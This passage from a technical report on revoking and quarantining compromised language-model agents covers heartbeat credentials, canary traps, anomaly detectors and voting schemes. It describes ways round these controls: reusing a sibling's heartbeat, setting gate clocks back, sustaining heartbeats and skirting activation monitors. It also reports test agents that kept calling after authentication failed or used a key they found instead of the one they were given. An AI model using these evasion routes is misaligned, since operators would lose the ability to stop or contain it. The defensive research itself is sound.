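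The count must also be kept per authorisation rather than per token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) points out that an agent can escape a per-token limit by obtaining a fresh token for the same authorisation.

### Heartbeats from the parent agent

If the operator shuts down only Supervisor, its two Workers can keep using their tokens until they expire. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, calls such sub-agents zombies. In the paper's scheme, the parent signs a short statement, called a heartbeat, at fixed intervals, and a child must include a recent one whenever it authenticates. When the heartbeats stop, the children's credentials soon stop working, and nobody has to notify the gates.

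Each agent has one key pair for its identity and another for its heartbeats. When Supervisor starts a Worker, it computes the Worker's private key from its own secret and the Worker's name. It also gives the Worker a credential that contains the hash H(P ∥ name), where P is Supervisor's public heartbeat key and ∥ denotes concatenation. Every gate stores P in advance. Supervisor can therefore recompute both Workers' private keys at any time, so a Worker's signature doesn't prove that the Worker, rather than Supervisor, sent the message.

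The protocol then runs in three steps:

1. **Heartbeat.** Supervisor divides the current time by the interval and rounds down to get an epoch number. With an interval of ten seconds, everything from second 60 up to second 70 belongs to epoch 6. It signs H(P ∥ epoch) and sends the epoch number, the hash, the signature and P to its children.
2. **Proof.** The gate sends the Worker a random challenge. The Worker signs the challenge, the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature together, and returns its own signature, the epoch number, the heartbeat's signature and its credential.
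3. **Verification.** The gate works out the current epoch from its own clock and refuses the proof if the heartbeat is too many epochs old. It then verifies the heartbeat's signature with its stored copy of P, recomputes H(P ∥ name) and compares it with the hash in the credential, and verifies the Worker's signature.

For deeper hierarchies, the gate has to verify more signatures, in proportion to the number of levels.

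The verification step as printed omits two checks that a gate needs. The first is verifying the issuer's signature on the credential. Anyone can compute H(P ∥ name) from its public parts, so without this check an attacker could invent a new child and attach a copied heartbeat. Deochake's version for OAuth verifies the token's signature first. The second check is rejecting heartbeats dated in the future, which pass the age limit because their age is negative. Deochake's tests did reject them, so the code must contain the check. A parent can tell its children to shut down by sending a signed heartbeat with the highest possible epoch number, and without the second check, a child that disobeyed could use that heartbeat as permanent proof of authority.

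### The 40-second bound and its tests

A child can authenticate for at most W + h + e seconds after its parent stops, where W is the maximum heartbeat age, h is the heartbeat interval and e is the largest clock error. Deochake recommends an interval of 10 seconds and generally uses a maximum age of 30, so the gate accepts heartbeats up to three epochs old. If Supervisor stops at second 60, just after signing the heartbeat for epoch 6, gates accept that heartbeat through epoch 9, which ends at second 100, and the Workers can authenticate for another 40 seconds. If Supervisor stops just before signing it, the last heartbeat is from epoch 5 and the Workers have 30 seconds. A clock error of one second raises the bound from 40 seconds to 41.

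In the tests, children could authenticate for up to 39.2 seconds with these settings, within the bound of 40. With a two-second interval, they could authenticate for up to 7.8 seconds, within the bound of 8. One test with three levels of agents took 8.16 seconds, slightly over its bound of 8, but Deochake counts it as a pass.

Another test used five workers running on the language model GPT-4o-mini. After Deochake stopped their parent, workers with heartbeat credentials made 48 more tool calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. Workers with ordinary OAuth tokens made 175 in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for nearly an hour, because the tokens were valid for an hour and the services accepted them without checking with the issuer. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by ending the work sooner. With a live check with the issuer,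 OAuth would have stopped the workers sooner than heartbeats did. The paper's headline 90-fold improvement also depends on the one-hour lifetime, since it is 3,600 seconds divided by 40. Compared with five-minute credentials, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

The bound also held in a larger hierarchy of 49 agents on four levels. When Deochake stopped the top agent, all the agents below it lost access within 16 seconds, below the bound of 20. To test a misled model, Deochake instructed a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep going. The worker tried, but the service refused all ten calls it made after the heartbeat expired.

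All this assumes that the operator can stop the heartbeats. Deochake puts the heartbeat key in secure hardware, but an attacker who controls Supervisor's process may be able to keep the heartbeats going by requesting signatures from that hardware. It is safer to produce heartbeats on a separate machine that the operator can switch off.

### When an excluded child gets a heartbeat from a sibling

Quarantining Reader differs from shutting down Supervisor because the other agents should keep running. In Deochake's method, the parent keeps sending heartbeats to its other children but not to the revoked one, whose last heartbeat eventually expires.

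Suppose the operator runs a heartbeat service as the parent of the retailer's seven agents, and at second 60 the service stops sending heartbeats to Reader but keeps sending them to Reviewer. A heartbeat doesn't specify which child it is for, so Reader can use a copy of Reviewer's. The copy is recent and has a valid signature. The hash in Reader's credential also matches, because it is computed from Reader's own name and the shared parent's key. Reader still has its private key and signs the challenge with it, so the gate accepts the proof.

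Reader can easily get a copy of the heartbeat, because each time Reviewer authenticates to another agent, its proof contains the epoch number and the heartbeat's signature, which is all Reader needs. One distribution method Deochake suggests even has agents forward heartbeats to each other. As long as Reader receives new copies, it can continue until its credential expires. Deochake recommends a long expiry time, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats are supposed to cut off excluded agents sooner. At two messages a second, a 24-hour expiry would allow up to 172,800 messages instead of 80. None of the published tests covers an excluded child with access to a sibling's heartbeat.

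The parent could close the gap by signing a separate heartbeat for each child, over H(P ∥ epoch ∥ name), and having the gate check the name. Deochake measured 0.05 milliseconds to generate a heartbeat, so seven would take well under a millisecond every ten seconds. Alternatively, the parent could keep a single heartbeat and include a signed list of excluded children in it. Reader would then have to use a heartbeat from before its exclusion, which would become too old within the usual 40 seconds.

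### Clock error

The heartbeat check needs an accurate clock but no network connection. If the gate's clock is ahead, heartbeats look older than they are and the gate refuses agents too early. If it is behind, old heartbeats look recent. In Deochake's measurements, a gate 10 seconds behind accepted a revoked agent for 50 seconds, and one 30 seconds behind accepted it for 70. Standard network time synchronisation keeps the error below a tenth of a second, which hardly matters in normal operation. But an attacker who can set a gate's clock back can extend Reader's authority.

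Deochake tested numbered heartbeats for machines without a reliable clock. The gate stores the highest number it has received and accepts only heartbeats numbered one to three above it. This works while new heartbeats keep arriving. But a gate that has received nothing from any other agent can't measure how much time has passed, so it would accept a heartbeat that Reader had saved for a week.

Another approach avoids comparing clocks. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that gives each computer in a cluster a lease, a permission that lapses unless the control servers renew it. The computer times the lease on its own clock, starting when it sent its request, and subtracts a safety margin. It therefore stops relying on the lease before the lease expires on any control server. A gate could likewise measure the age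 of an issuer's answer from when it sent the request, so that a delayed answer doesn't count as fresh.

### Reader's messages after second 60

The table applies each method to Reader, which still sends two messages a second. The counts exclude the 120 messages it sent before the order. The last column gives the traffic each method causes in normal operation.

| Method and setting | Longest time Reader can continue | Most messages | Routine requests or updates per minute |
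|---|---|---|---|
| Query for every message, answered in 0.1 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1 | 120 |
| Pushed revocation, delivered in 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 | 0 |
| Status list, fetched every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | 2 for each gate |
| Separate heartbeat for Reader, 10-second interval, 30-second maximum age | 40 seconds | 80 | 6 |
| Five-minute credential, no live check | 300 seconds | 600 | 0.2 |
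| 20 uses in total across all gates | No time limit | 20 | 6 |

The 600 and the 20 are worst cases, in which Reader has renewed its credential just before the order. If the order comes at a random point between renewals, Reader has about half as many messages left on average.

The use limit and the heartbeat cause the same routine traffic here, but the use limit allows far fewer messages if the attacker speeds Reader up. At 100 messages a second, Reader could send 4,000 messages before its heartbeat became too old and 30,000 before a five-minute credential expired, but the use limit would still stop it after 20. Combining the two checks makes sense because the heartbeat can stop an attacker who sends too slowly to reach the use limit soon.

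These figures exclude work that a peer has already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that queued messages and credentials derived from the revoked one can still have effects. Payments' gate should therefore repeat the check just before it sends money, rather than rely on the result from when the order arrived.

### When the check cannot be made

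Suppose the issuer stops responding at second 55. A gate that checks the sender's credential with the issuer on every message must then either reject all messages or accept messages from agents whose credentials may have been revoked.

Accepting messages when the issuer is unreachable keeps refunds moving, and most of the time the agents are uncompromised. But it gives the attacker a reason to overload the issuer or cut the connection to it, because Reader then keeps its authority despite the revocation. Deochake criticises OAuth's live query for letting agents through when the issuer is unreachable, but whoever configures the gate can choose to treat a missing answer as a refusal instead.

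Refusing messages when the sender's credential can't be checked keeps Reader out, but it also stops seven healthy agents. An attacker who can block the issuer can therefore halt the cluster without compromising any agent. With Deochake's recommended settings, legitimate agents lose access after about 40 seconds without heartbeats, which the paper concedes is unacceptable for critical work.

Occasional packet loss is a smaller problem. Deochake simulated 100 children over 100 ten-second intervals and counted how often gates refused a legitimate child because of lost heartbeats. The rate was 0.01 per cent when the network lost 1 per cent of heartbeats, 0.15 per cent at 10 per cent loss and 1.24 per cent at 30 per cent. A gate normally refuses a child only after it misses four heartbeats in a row, which at 10 per cent loss happens about once in 10,000. Most of the other refusals probably affected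 children that had missed their very first heartbeat and had no older one to use. Reducing the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised the rate at 10 per cent loss from 0.15 to 1.11 per cent.

Sending each heartbeat over two independent routes cut that 0.15 per cent to 0.01 per cent. Giving the children three heartbeats in advance had the same effect but lengthens the window, although Deochake lists it among the measures that don't weaken safety. If Reader already holds the next three heartbeats when the operator revokes it, it can continue for another 30 seconds, or 70 in all, and send 140 messages.

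These rates assume that each heartbeat is lost independently of the others, but real failures often affect a whole group of agents at once. When Deochake simulated agents that each forwarded heartbeats to three random peers, gates refused about 11 per cent of legitimate attempts however reliable the network was, because some agents had no path to the parent. These refusals disappeared when each agent forwarded to five peers.

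A refusal does not necessarily ruin work in progress. Metere ran a physics simulation on 16 processes, each under a supervising program that paused it when its lease ran out. Metere then blocked renewals by stopping two of the four control servers, and all 16 processes paused within 3.23 seconds. They resumed 1.32 seconds after the servers restarted, and the job finished normally. An agent paused in the middle of an exchange with an outside payment service may not recover as smoothly, because the service may time out.

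A gate can apply different checks to different actions. Metere's system always allows reversible actions and requires a valid lease only for irreversible ones. Goujon proposes issuing permissions in advance for a limited set of low-risk and moderate-risk actions, each with a short expiry time and a quota. Gates can still check these permissions during an outage, while high-risk actions stop. The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements.

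During an issuer outage in the refund cluster, Reviewer's gate could keep accepting Reader's reports for a minute after it last confirmed Reader's status, while Payments' gate refuses any order whose sender it can't confirm. A report is reversible in that someone can delete it, but it can also lead to a payment once the issuer is back. If Reviewer accepts a false report during the outage and Supervisor orders a refund afterwards, Payments' gate will accept the order because Supervisor's credential is valid. Reviewer's gate therefore has to mark every message it accepts without a check, and anything derived from that message has to carry the mark until a gate confirms what Reader's status was when Reviewer accepted it.

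## Deciding which agent to quarantine, and on whose word

Credential checks limit what Reader can do after second 60, but they don't affect the 120 messages it has already sent. Only an earlier decision would reduce that number, since Reader had sent 20 by second 10. But an earlier decision rests on weaker evidence, and a wrong one cuts off a healthy agent. An attacker may want that, because getting Payments quarantined stops refunds as effectively as breaking into it.

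### Signatures and message patterns

A failed signature check is poor evidence against the agent named as the sender. Anyone who can reach Reviewer's gate can send a badly signed message in Reader's name, and a formatting difference can make a genuine message fail. If failed signatures led to quarantine, an outsider with no key could get any agent removed. Signature checks also don't detect a Reader that has been misled, because it still signs everything correctly.

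Valid signatures can be stronger evidence against an agent than invalid ones. If Reviewer receives two different messages numbered 14, both signed with Reader's key, either a second program has the key or Reader's software is faulty. The operator can act without knowing which, because in both cases the key no longer identifies one working program.

Other signals come from an agent's behaviour, such as how often it sends messages and to whom. An attacker can leave both unchanged by keeping Reader at two messages a second to its usual recipients, so many detectors also examine message content. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 detection methods on agents that solved escape-room puzzles with known answers, so software could label each of 17,180 steps as right or wrong. About 20 per cent were wrong. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4.

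The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Language models that judged steps without labelled examples scored 0.54 to 0.60. The best method trained on labelled errors scored 0.88, but few operators have thousands of labelled failures from their own cluster. When one error led to others, detectors tended to miss the first, which is the one an operator most needs to find.

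These were ordinary mistakes by agents that nobody had attacked. *CatchBench* (2026) describes the opposite gap in the security-detector tests it reviews, which focus on deliberate attacks rather than harmless failures such as outdated data. A healthy Reader that relied on an old tracking page might look compromised, and such tests would not show how often that causes a false alarm.

### A planted credential as a trap

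An operator can plant a false credential, often called a canary, that no agent has a reason to use, and treat any use of it as a sign of compromise. Ghifiardi (2026) tested this in *Optional Traps* with language-model agents as the attackers. Their target was a mock service that let clients with a valid key export its synthetic records. The service's deliberate weakness was a debugging page that revealed the real key.

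In the first study, the traps beside this weakness included a backup file with a false key and an outdated interface that, in one version, produced endless false leads. The attacking model, which had 9.7 billion parameters, ignored all the traps, read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Ghifiardi ran only one session with each version, but the result shows that an attacker with a working route does not need to explore.

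Ghifiardi then put the trap where the leak had been. A 4-billion-parameter model attacked the service 20 times under each of three conditions.

| Debugging page | Sessions in which the attacker exported records | Sessions in which the gateway revoked the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Reveals a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

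Removing the leak by itself prevented every theft, so the canary added detection but no measurable prevention. In the one session without a revocation, the model read the page but presented a credential that the gateway didn't recognise, and it ran out of turns. With only 20 sessions, the true theft rate under either defence could be as high as 16 per cent. Ghifiardi also told the model where to look, so the 19 revocations don't show how often an attacker would find the bait unaided.

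The third study measured the speed of the response on a cloud server. The attacking client held a valid token, so only a revocation could stop it. When the client logged in to a decoy service, the gateway revoked it and refused its next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, or 89 milliseconds after the decoy recorded the login. A legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway also rejected a forged alert from the attacker and a replayed one. Without those checks, an attacker could have used the alarm system to accuse healthy agents. The timing comes from a single run, though an earlier version took a similar 266 milliseconds.

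In the fourth study, groups of agents attacked together. In one run, the gateway cut off three of five attackers 39, 54 and 59 seconds after serving them the canary. It refused 58 later requests from them while the other agents kept their access. The delay was the time each agent took to use the canary, because the gateway acted as soon as it did. At Reader's rate, each could have sent 78 to 118 messages by then, which is hardly better than the operator's 120. The run had no thefts, but that is weak evidence that the defence worked, because all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist.

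In another run, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and lost its access. In the other two runs with language models, one legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone, and the other ran out of time. Three agents are too few to estimate an error rate, but the first case contradicts the assumption behind traps, that only intruders touch them. A compromised Reader could exploit this by sending Reviewer a canary key with a plausible reason to use it.

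Larger models might recognise the bait more often or find ways around it. In the refund cluster, a canary could catch an attacker who searches for keys, but not one who only wants Reader to report false damage.

### Detectors that read the graph of exchanges

A false damage report may look harmless by itself, so some detectors also consider who wrote to whom. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the cluster as a graph, with agents as nodes and their exchanges as links. After each round of conversation, a model turns the messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A neural network trained on labelled attacks then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it, and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of the agents it suspects.

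Wang and colleagues report that a detection method recognised attackers with over 80 per cent accuracy in a role-playing framework, but they don't report missed attackers and false alarms separately. They concede that some other agents are already compromised by the time the method identifies an attacker.

*INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the original attackers from the agents they have misled. It replaces the attackers and rewrites the misled agents' replies. After three rounds in a test of attacks through tools, 67.5 per cent of agents misbehaved without a defence, 13.1 per cent with G-Safeguard and 2.1 per cent with INFA-Guard. These figures measure the whole defence, so they don't show how often INFA-Guard accused a healthy agent.

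To reduce false alarms, INFA-Guard uses a rule that assumes an agent can be misled only by a neighbour in the graph. If a suspect has no suspicious neighbours and is more than two links from any known attacker, the system clears it unless the suspicion is growing. Otherwise it flags the most suspicious neighbour. In the refund cluster, this rule could fail if the graph covers messages but not the case files. A Worker misled by Reader's entry in Records might then have no suspicious neighbour, and the system could clear the Worker or flag an innocent peer.

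*When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error rate. The paper's own detector, AcMAS, ignores the graph and examines the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing a reply. AcMAS averages the activations from known healthy runs and flags an agent whose activations point in a direction too different from that average. The table gives the error-rate ranges across five attack tests.

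| Detector | Compromised agents flagged, agents taking turns in rounds | Healthy agents flagged, same setting | Compromised agents flagged, agents working as tasks arrive | Healthy agents flagged, same setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 78–82% | 20–26% | 49–55% | 45–50% |
| BlindGuard, a graph detector trained without labelled attacks | 59–63% | 30–35% | 37–42% | 52–56% |
| AcMAS | 93–95% | 4–6% | 92–94% | 5–7% |

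The refund cluster handles tasks as they arrive, and in tests of that setting, alarms from either graph detector were almost useless. BlindGuard flagged healthy agents more often than compromised ones. Both detectors' results also varied widely between runs, and the researchers were comparing these detectors with their own system.

AcMAS needs access to the activations, which the retailer has only for open models on its own machines, so it can't use AcMAS on a model behind a commercial interface or on Supplier. Xu and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could shift the activations slowly enough to avoid detection.

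### How many alarms are correct

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when compromise is rare. Suppose 1 agent in 1,000 is compromised, and a detector flags 99 per cent of compromised agents and 1 per cent of healthy ones. Out of 100,000 agents, 100 are compromised and 99 of them trigger an alarm, but so do 999 of the 99,900 healthy agents. Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, or about 9 per cent.

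In one test, AcMAS detected 94 per cent of compromised agents and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of healthy ones. At those rates, if one agent in 1,000 were compromised, fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms would be correct. Most of its alarms in the experiments were correct because Xu and colleagues compromised up to 40 per cent of the agents.

The unit in which the false-alarm rate is measured also matters. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of messages and the seven healthy agents each send two messages a second, the operator gets about eight false alarms a minute.

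A second signal can help a great deal. If another detector has the same 99 and 1 per cent rates and its errors are independent, both detectors flag 98 compromised agents and 10 healthy ones, so about 91 per cent of the joint alarms are correct. But independence is hard to achieve. Two detectors that react to unusual wording will both raise false alarms on the same odd but harmless web page. Yang and colleagues similarly warn that agreement among agents can overstate the evidence when the agents share a model or a source.

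### False accusations and voting thresholds

A compromised agent can also report its healthy peers. One response is to quarantine an agent only when enough peers vote to do so. Suppose there are *n* voters, *f* of them compromised, and a quarantine takes *t* votes. The compromised voters can't quarantine a healthy agent on their own if *t* > *f*, and the honest voters can quarantine a compromised agent on their own if *t* ≤ *n* − *f*. In the refund cluster the accused doesn't vote, which leaves seven voters. If two of them are compromised, a threshold of three, four or five meets both conditions.

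This optimistically assumes that every honest voter has seen the evidence and judged it correctly. If only Reviewer and Supervisor receive Reader's reports, only those two can testify against it, so even a threshold of three can't be met. Honest voters can also be wrong, as when agents on Microsoft's platform made up corroboration for a false accusation. If the attacker can persuade *m* honest voters to accuse a healthy agent, and *w* honest voters lack the evidence against a compromised one, the condition becomes *f* + *m* < *t* ≤ *n* − *f* − *w*. If *m* and *w* are both 1, only a threshold of four works, and if both are 2, no threshold works.

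The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't create voters. A compromised Supervisor that can start more Workers could give itself a majority, so new agents shouldn't get a vote automatically. Votes need signatures so that each gate can count them itself. They also need an expiry date. Moore, Clulow and colleagues (2007), in *New Strategies for Revocation in Ad-Hoc Networks*, explain that otherwise complaints spread over an agent's lifetime count the same as a sudden burst.

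Moore and colleagues studied networks of small devices, such as battlefield sensors, that operate without a central authority. They warn that an attacker with enough votes to reach the threshold can evict every healthy device in the area. With a threshold of three, three compromised agents could remove the other five in the refund cluster one after another.

They also propose reversing the vote, so that each device needs its neighbours' approval at regular intervals to stay in the network. This makes removal the default, but a compromised device keeps its access until the current interval ends. With seven voters, two of them compromised, the required number of approvals is again between three and five. If fewer than three were required, the two could keep a compromised peer in, and if more than five were required, they could block a healthy one.

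### Making the accuser pay

*Suicide for the Common Good* (Clulow and Moore, 2006) proposes that one device should be able to evict another by giving up its own membership. The accuser broadcasts a signed note naming itself and the accused, and the other devices ignore both from then on. This is much faster than a vote, and a compromised device can remove at most one healthy device. If several devices accuse the same suspect at once, the others accept only the earliest note, because otherwise an attacker could misbehave openly to make many healthy devices sacrifice themselves.

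The scheme suits large numbers of interchangeable sensors with one owner. Clulow and Moore require that devices have similar value, so that a tiny sensor can't remove a base station by sacrificing itself. In the refund cluster, a compromised Worker could sacrifice itself to remove Payments, and Supervisor could easily start a replacement Worker. Supplier's company would also have little reason to sacrifice its agent for the retailer's benefit. Clulow and Moore consider the scheme inappropriate when the accuser has proof that everyone can check, since nobody then needs to rely on the accuser's sincerity.

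### Central decisions and checkable evidence

A central authority is simpler where one exists. The retailer runs seven of the eight agents, and their gates can accept quarantine orders from a single operator service, so no compromised agent gets a vote. But the authority may not observe the misbehaviour directly. Moore and colleagues describe a case where one device tells a base station that another has made contradictory statements, and the second device denies it. The base station can determine only that one of them is misbehaving. Whoever controls the authority can also quarantine any agent, and Supplier's company may not want to take the retailer's word.

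An alert that carries its own evidence reduces the need to trust its sender. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2008) uses such alerts to stop internet worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A computer that detects an infection attempt sends other computers an alert describing how the attack works. Each recipient reproduces the infection in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. If the attack succeeds there, this proves that the recipient's software is vulnerable, whoever sent the alert, and the recipient creates a filter that blocks the attack. False alerts from a compromised computer fail this check, however many it sends.

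The two messages numbered 14 work similarly for agents. Reviewer can attach both to an alert, and any gate, including Supplier's, can verify the signatures and confirm that the contents differ. This works only if each agent signs with its own key, because Reviewer could have forged messages protected by a shared secret.

Much misbehaviour leaves no such proof. Someone has to examine parcel 4417 to learn that Reader's signed report about it is false. Replaying the malicious web page to a copy of Reader's model is weaker evidence than replaying a worm, because the model may respond differently each time. Even a successful replay shows only that the page can mislead the model, not that it misled Reader. That result would still justify blocking the page for every agent, much as *Vigilante* blocks an attack without first deciding which computer to blame.

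The retailer could therefore let its operator service quarantine the retailer's own agents on any sufficiently strong combination of signals, and send any checkable evidence to Supplier's company. Votes could prompt the operator to investigate, but a vote among seven agents that share models and sources is weak grounds for removing one of them.

### Temporary quarantine or permanent revocation

An alarm that is right only 9 per cent of the time can still justify pausing the agent it flags. Such a detector produces about ten false alarms for every correct one, so a pause is worthwhile if leaving a compromised agent running would do more than ten times as much harm as pausing a healthy one. Pausing Reader for a few minutes delays some refunds, while a false report from a compromised Reader can send money to a thief. Permanently removing a healthy agent does more harm than pausing it, so the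 same alarm may not justify removal.

Even a short quarantine can disrupt the cluster's work if no other agent can replace the quarantined one. When Xu and colleagues tested five specialised agents that answered questions together, isolating the agents that G-Safeguard flagged reduced the share of tasks the group completed from 96 to 68 per cent. If the signal against Payments is weak, the operator could first hold only large refunds, or only refunds that depend on Reader's reports.

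Ghifiardi recommends reversible measures because a legitimate agent may take the bait. The gateway in those tests revoked clients for 15 minutes. A time limit also reduces what a false accuser can gain, but the accuser can try again. Four successful accusations an hour would keep Payments out permanently, so the operator should limit how often one agent's unsupported accusation can trigger a quarantine. The gates also have to keep the suspect's public key and mark it as blocked. If they delete it, as some sensor networks do, a temporary measure becomes permanent.

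Permanent revocation is right once there is good evidence that someone has copied the key or taken over the process, because a stolen key is still unsafe after 15 minutes. The retailer can keep Reader's role filled by starting a new instance with a new key. If the attacker only misled the model, the key may be sound, but the malicious text may still be in Reader's context or memory.

If the quarantine expires while the malicious text is still there, Reader goes back to sending two false messages a second. Automatic release therefore suits only weak alarms with no further evidence. For stronger alarms, the time limit should be a deadline for the operator to investigate, and Reader should stay quarantined until it passes the checks for returning to work.

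## Spreading the quarantine through the cluster

When the operator orders Reader into quarantine at second 60, the gates of its seven peers are still accepting its messages. Before telling them anything, the operator has to decide whether to withdraw one delegation, revoke one agent, or revoke an agent and everything it started.

### Withdrawing one delegation

Suppose the retailer lets Supervisor and Reviewer read case files. Each of them lets Worker 1 read them too, and Worker 1 passes the permission on to Supplier. Drawn as a graph, with an arrow for each delegation, there are two chains:

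- retailer → Supervisor → Worker 1 → Supplier
- retailer → Reviewer → Worker 1 → Supplier

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose a permission when someone withdraws one of these arrows. They assume that any one source of authority is enough, so an agent keeps the permission while at least one unbroken chain connects it to a root, here the retailer. Let G be the graph, reach(G) the set of agents with such a chain, and e the withdrawn delegation. The agents that should lose the permission are

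T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where \ means "without". A program can find them by tracing the graph twice, once with e and once without it, and comparing the results.

If Supervisor withdraws its delegation to Worker 1, nobody should lose the permission, because the chain through Reviewer is intact. A simpler system treats delegations as a tree and revokes everything below the withdrawn one. It would cut off both Worker 1 and Supplier, although Reviewer still authorises them.

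Revocation can also cut off too few agents at an organisation's border. Suppose Reviewer never delegated to Worker 1, so Supervisor's withdrawal should cut off both Worker 1 and Supplier. If the retailer's system follows delegations only among the retailer's own agents, it revokes Worker 1 but not Supplier.

Simultaneous withdrawals can also revoke too little. If Supervisor and Reviewer both withdraw their delegations and the system evaluates each withdrawal against the original graph, it finds the other chain intact both times and revokes no agents. The system has to remove both delegations before computing the result, or update the graph after the first withdrawal. VERA tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs. In about 21 per cent of them, evaluating each withdrawal separately left at least one agent with authority it should have lost.

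They also tested the rule on workflows they had built in LangGraph. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, some agent had more than one source of authority, and in 8, agents under different organisations shared one. The team then replayed 1,960 withdrawals:

| Method | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke everything below the withdrawn delegation | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where it had another source of authority |
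| Stop at the organisation's border | 49.0% | Missed an agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed the border |
| VERA's rule | 100% | None |

The 100 per cent figure is not very informative, because VERA's rule also defines the right result. The 20 repetitions were deterministic, so the percentages apply only to 25 designed cases, not to the systems companies run.

Supplier's company may want to verify that a revocation removes the right agents without seeing the retailer's whole graph. VERA's proof includes one intact chain for each agent that keeps its authority and, for each agent that loses it, a signed list of all the delegations that agent had accepted. Without the complete list, the retailer could leave out Reviewer's delegation and make Worker 1 look disconnected. The verifier rejected all 40 attempts to do this. Checking a proof for a graph of 2,000 agents took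 about 0.46 seconds, and a gate does this check once per revocation, not for every message.

### When the agent itself is compromised

Sparing Worker 1 is right when Supervisor merely no longer needs its help, but not when Worker 1 is compromised, because an attacker who controls it can use Reviewer's permission just as well as Supervisor's. The operator then has to revoke Worker 1's identity and every delegation to or from it. VERA likewise describes revoking the whole agent as appropriate when someone has stolen its key. The formula still helps to find the agents that depended on Worker 1, if the second trace leaves out Worker 1 itself and not just one arrow.

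A second source of authority also doesn't make an agent safe if a compromised agent started it. If an attacker controls Supervisor, Supervisor may have started both Workers with malicious instructions. Under Deochake's heartbeat scheme, it could also recompute their private keys. The operator should therefore quarantine the Workers with Supervisor, even though Reviewer still authorizes them, and start replacements with new keys. The operator needs a record of which agent started which, because a graph of delegations may not show this.

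Reader has not started any other agents, so the quarantine order can name Reader alone. Its peers may have accepted its false reports, but revoking the identities of all seven would stop the cluster, and the operator can deal with the reports separately.

### Push, polling and gossip

Push is the fastest method when the connections work, but the operator's service needs a complete list of gates and has to detect when one doesn't respond. With polling, each gate requests new orders at fixed intervals, so an order waits half an interval on average. But a polling gate can detect when its own request has failed and start refusing messages. A gate that relies on push can't distinguish an outage from a period with no new orders, because it receives nothing in either case.

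In gossip, gates pass the order on to each other. *Distributed Attestation Revocation in Self-Sovereign Identity* (Chotkan, Decouchant and Pouwelse, 2022) describes such a method for people's digital identity documents. The issuer signs numbered sets of revocations. Each participant regularly tells some neighbours the latest number it has from each issuer. A neighbour that is behind requests the missing sets and checks the issuer's signature before storing them and passing them on, so it doesn't have to trust the sender. Each participant also chooses which issuers' revocations to accept.

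In one simulation, 340,000 revocations took up to 160 seconds to reach 100,000 participants, and the time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of participants. Those revocations came to about 11 megabytes, far more than a quarantine order. But the simulation assumed fast connections and participants that were always reachable. In a test with real network software, one device needed up to 1,066 seconds to send a million revocations to three others, largely because the network dropped packets and the software resent data.

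A neighbour can withhold a revocation order, though it can't forge one. If all of a gate's neighbours withhold the order, the gate never receives it. Chotkan and colleagues recommend direct connections to the issuer where possible. The refund cluster has only seven gates to reach, so gossip makes most sense there as a backup. If the service's connection to Payments fails, Reviewer could deliver the signed order instead.

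In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues compared such combinations in a model with 1,000 gateways, programs that check agents' calls to tools. They assumed that someone had blocked the operator's route to some gateways but left other routes open. With 20 per cent of gateways blocked, push backed up by peers and a readable log let through 0.9 calls per gateway after the revocation, compared with 50.5 for polling a signed log every ten seconds. Push with backup used eight messages per gateway, two more than polling. With 50 per cent blocked, push with backup still let through only 1.7 calls per gateway but needed 9.5 messages, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

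A plain event stream and a polled status list each failed to reach the blocked 20 per cent. Both were simplified models rather than real products, but the result supports giving important gates, such as Payments', a second, independent route.

### Shared security-event standards

Gates at different companies need a common format for the order. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, has two relevant specifications. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events such as "session revoked", and the Shared Signals Framework defines how a sender and a receiver exchange them by push or polling. Liu and colleagues tested both with Keycloak, an open-source identity server whose support for Shared Signals is experimental. When they logged a user out, Keycloak sent a signed event that their gateways could act on. The researchers had to write an adapter to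 translate the end of a login session into the withdrawal of a particular delegation.

Polling worked as an alternative to push, but it didn't recover pushed events that a receiver had acknowledged and then failed to pass to its gateway. Keycloak counted a pushed event as delivered once the receiver acknowledged it, and no longer made it available for polling. A backup route therefore has to keep the quarantine order available until the gateway confirms that it is enforcing the order.

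An order must also come from someone entitled to give it. The retailer issued Reader's credential, so Supplier's gate can accept the retailer's revocation of it without evidence of misconduct. The retailer can't revoke permissions that Supplier's company granted to its own agents. VERA enforces this limit by requiring the organisation that granted a delegation to sign any withdrawal of it.

### Revocation across organisations

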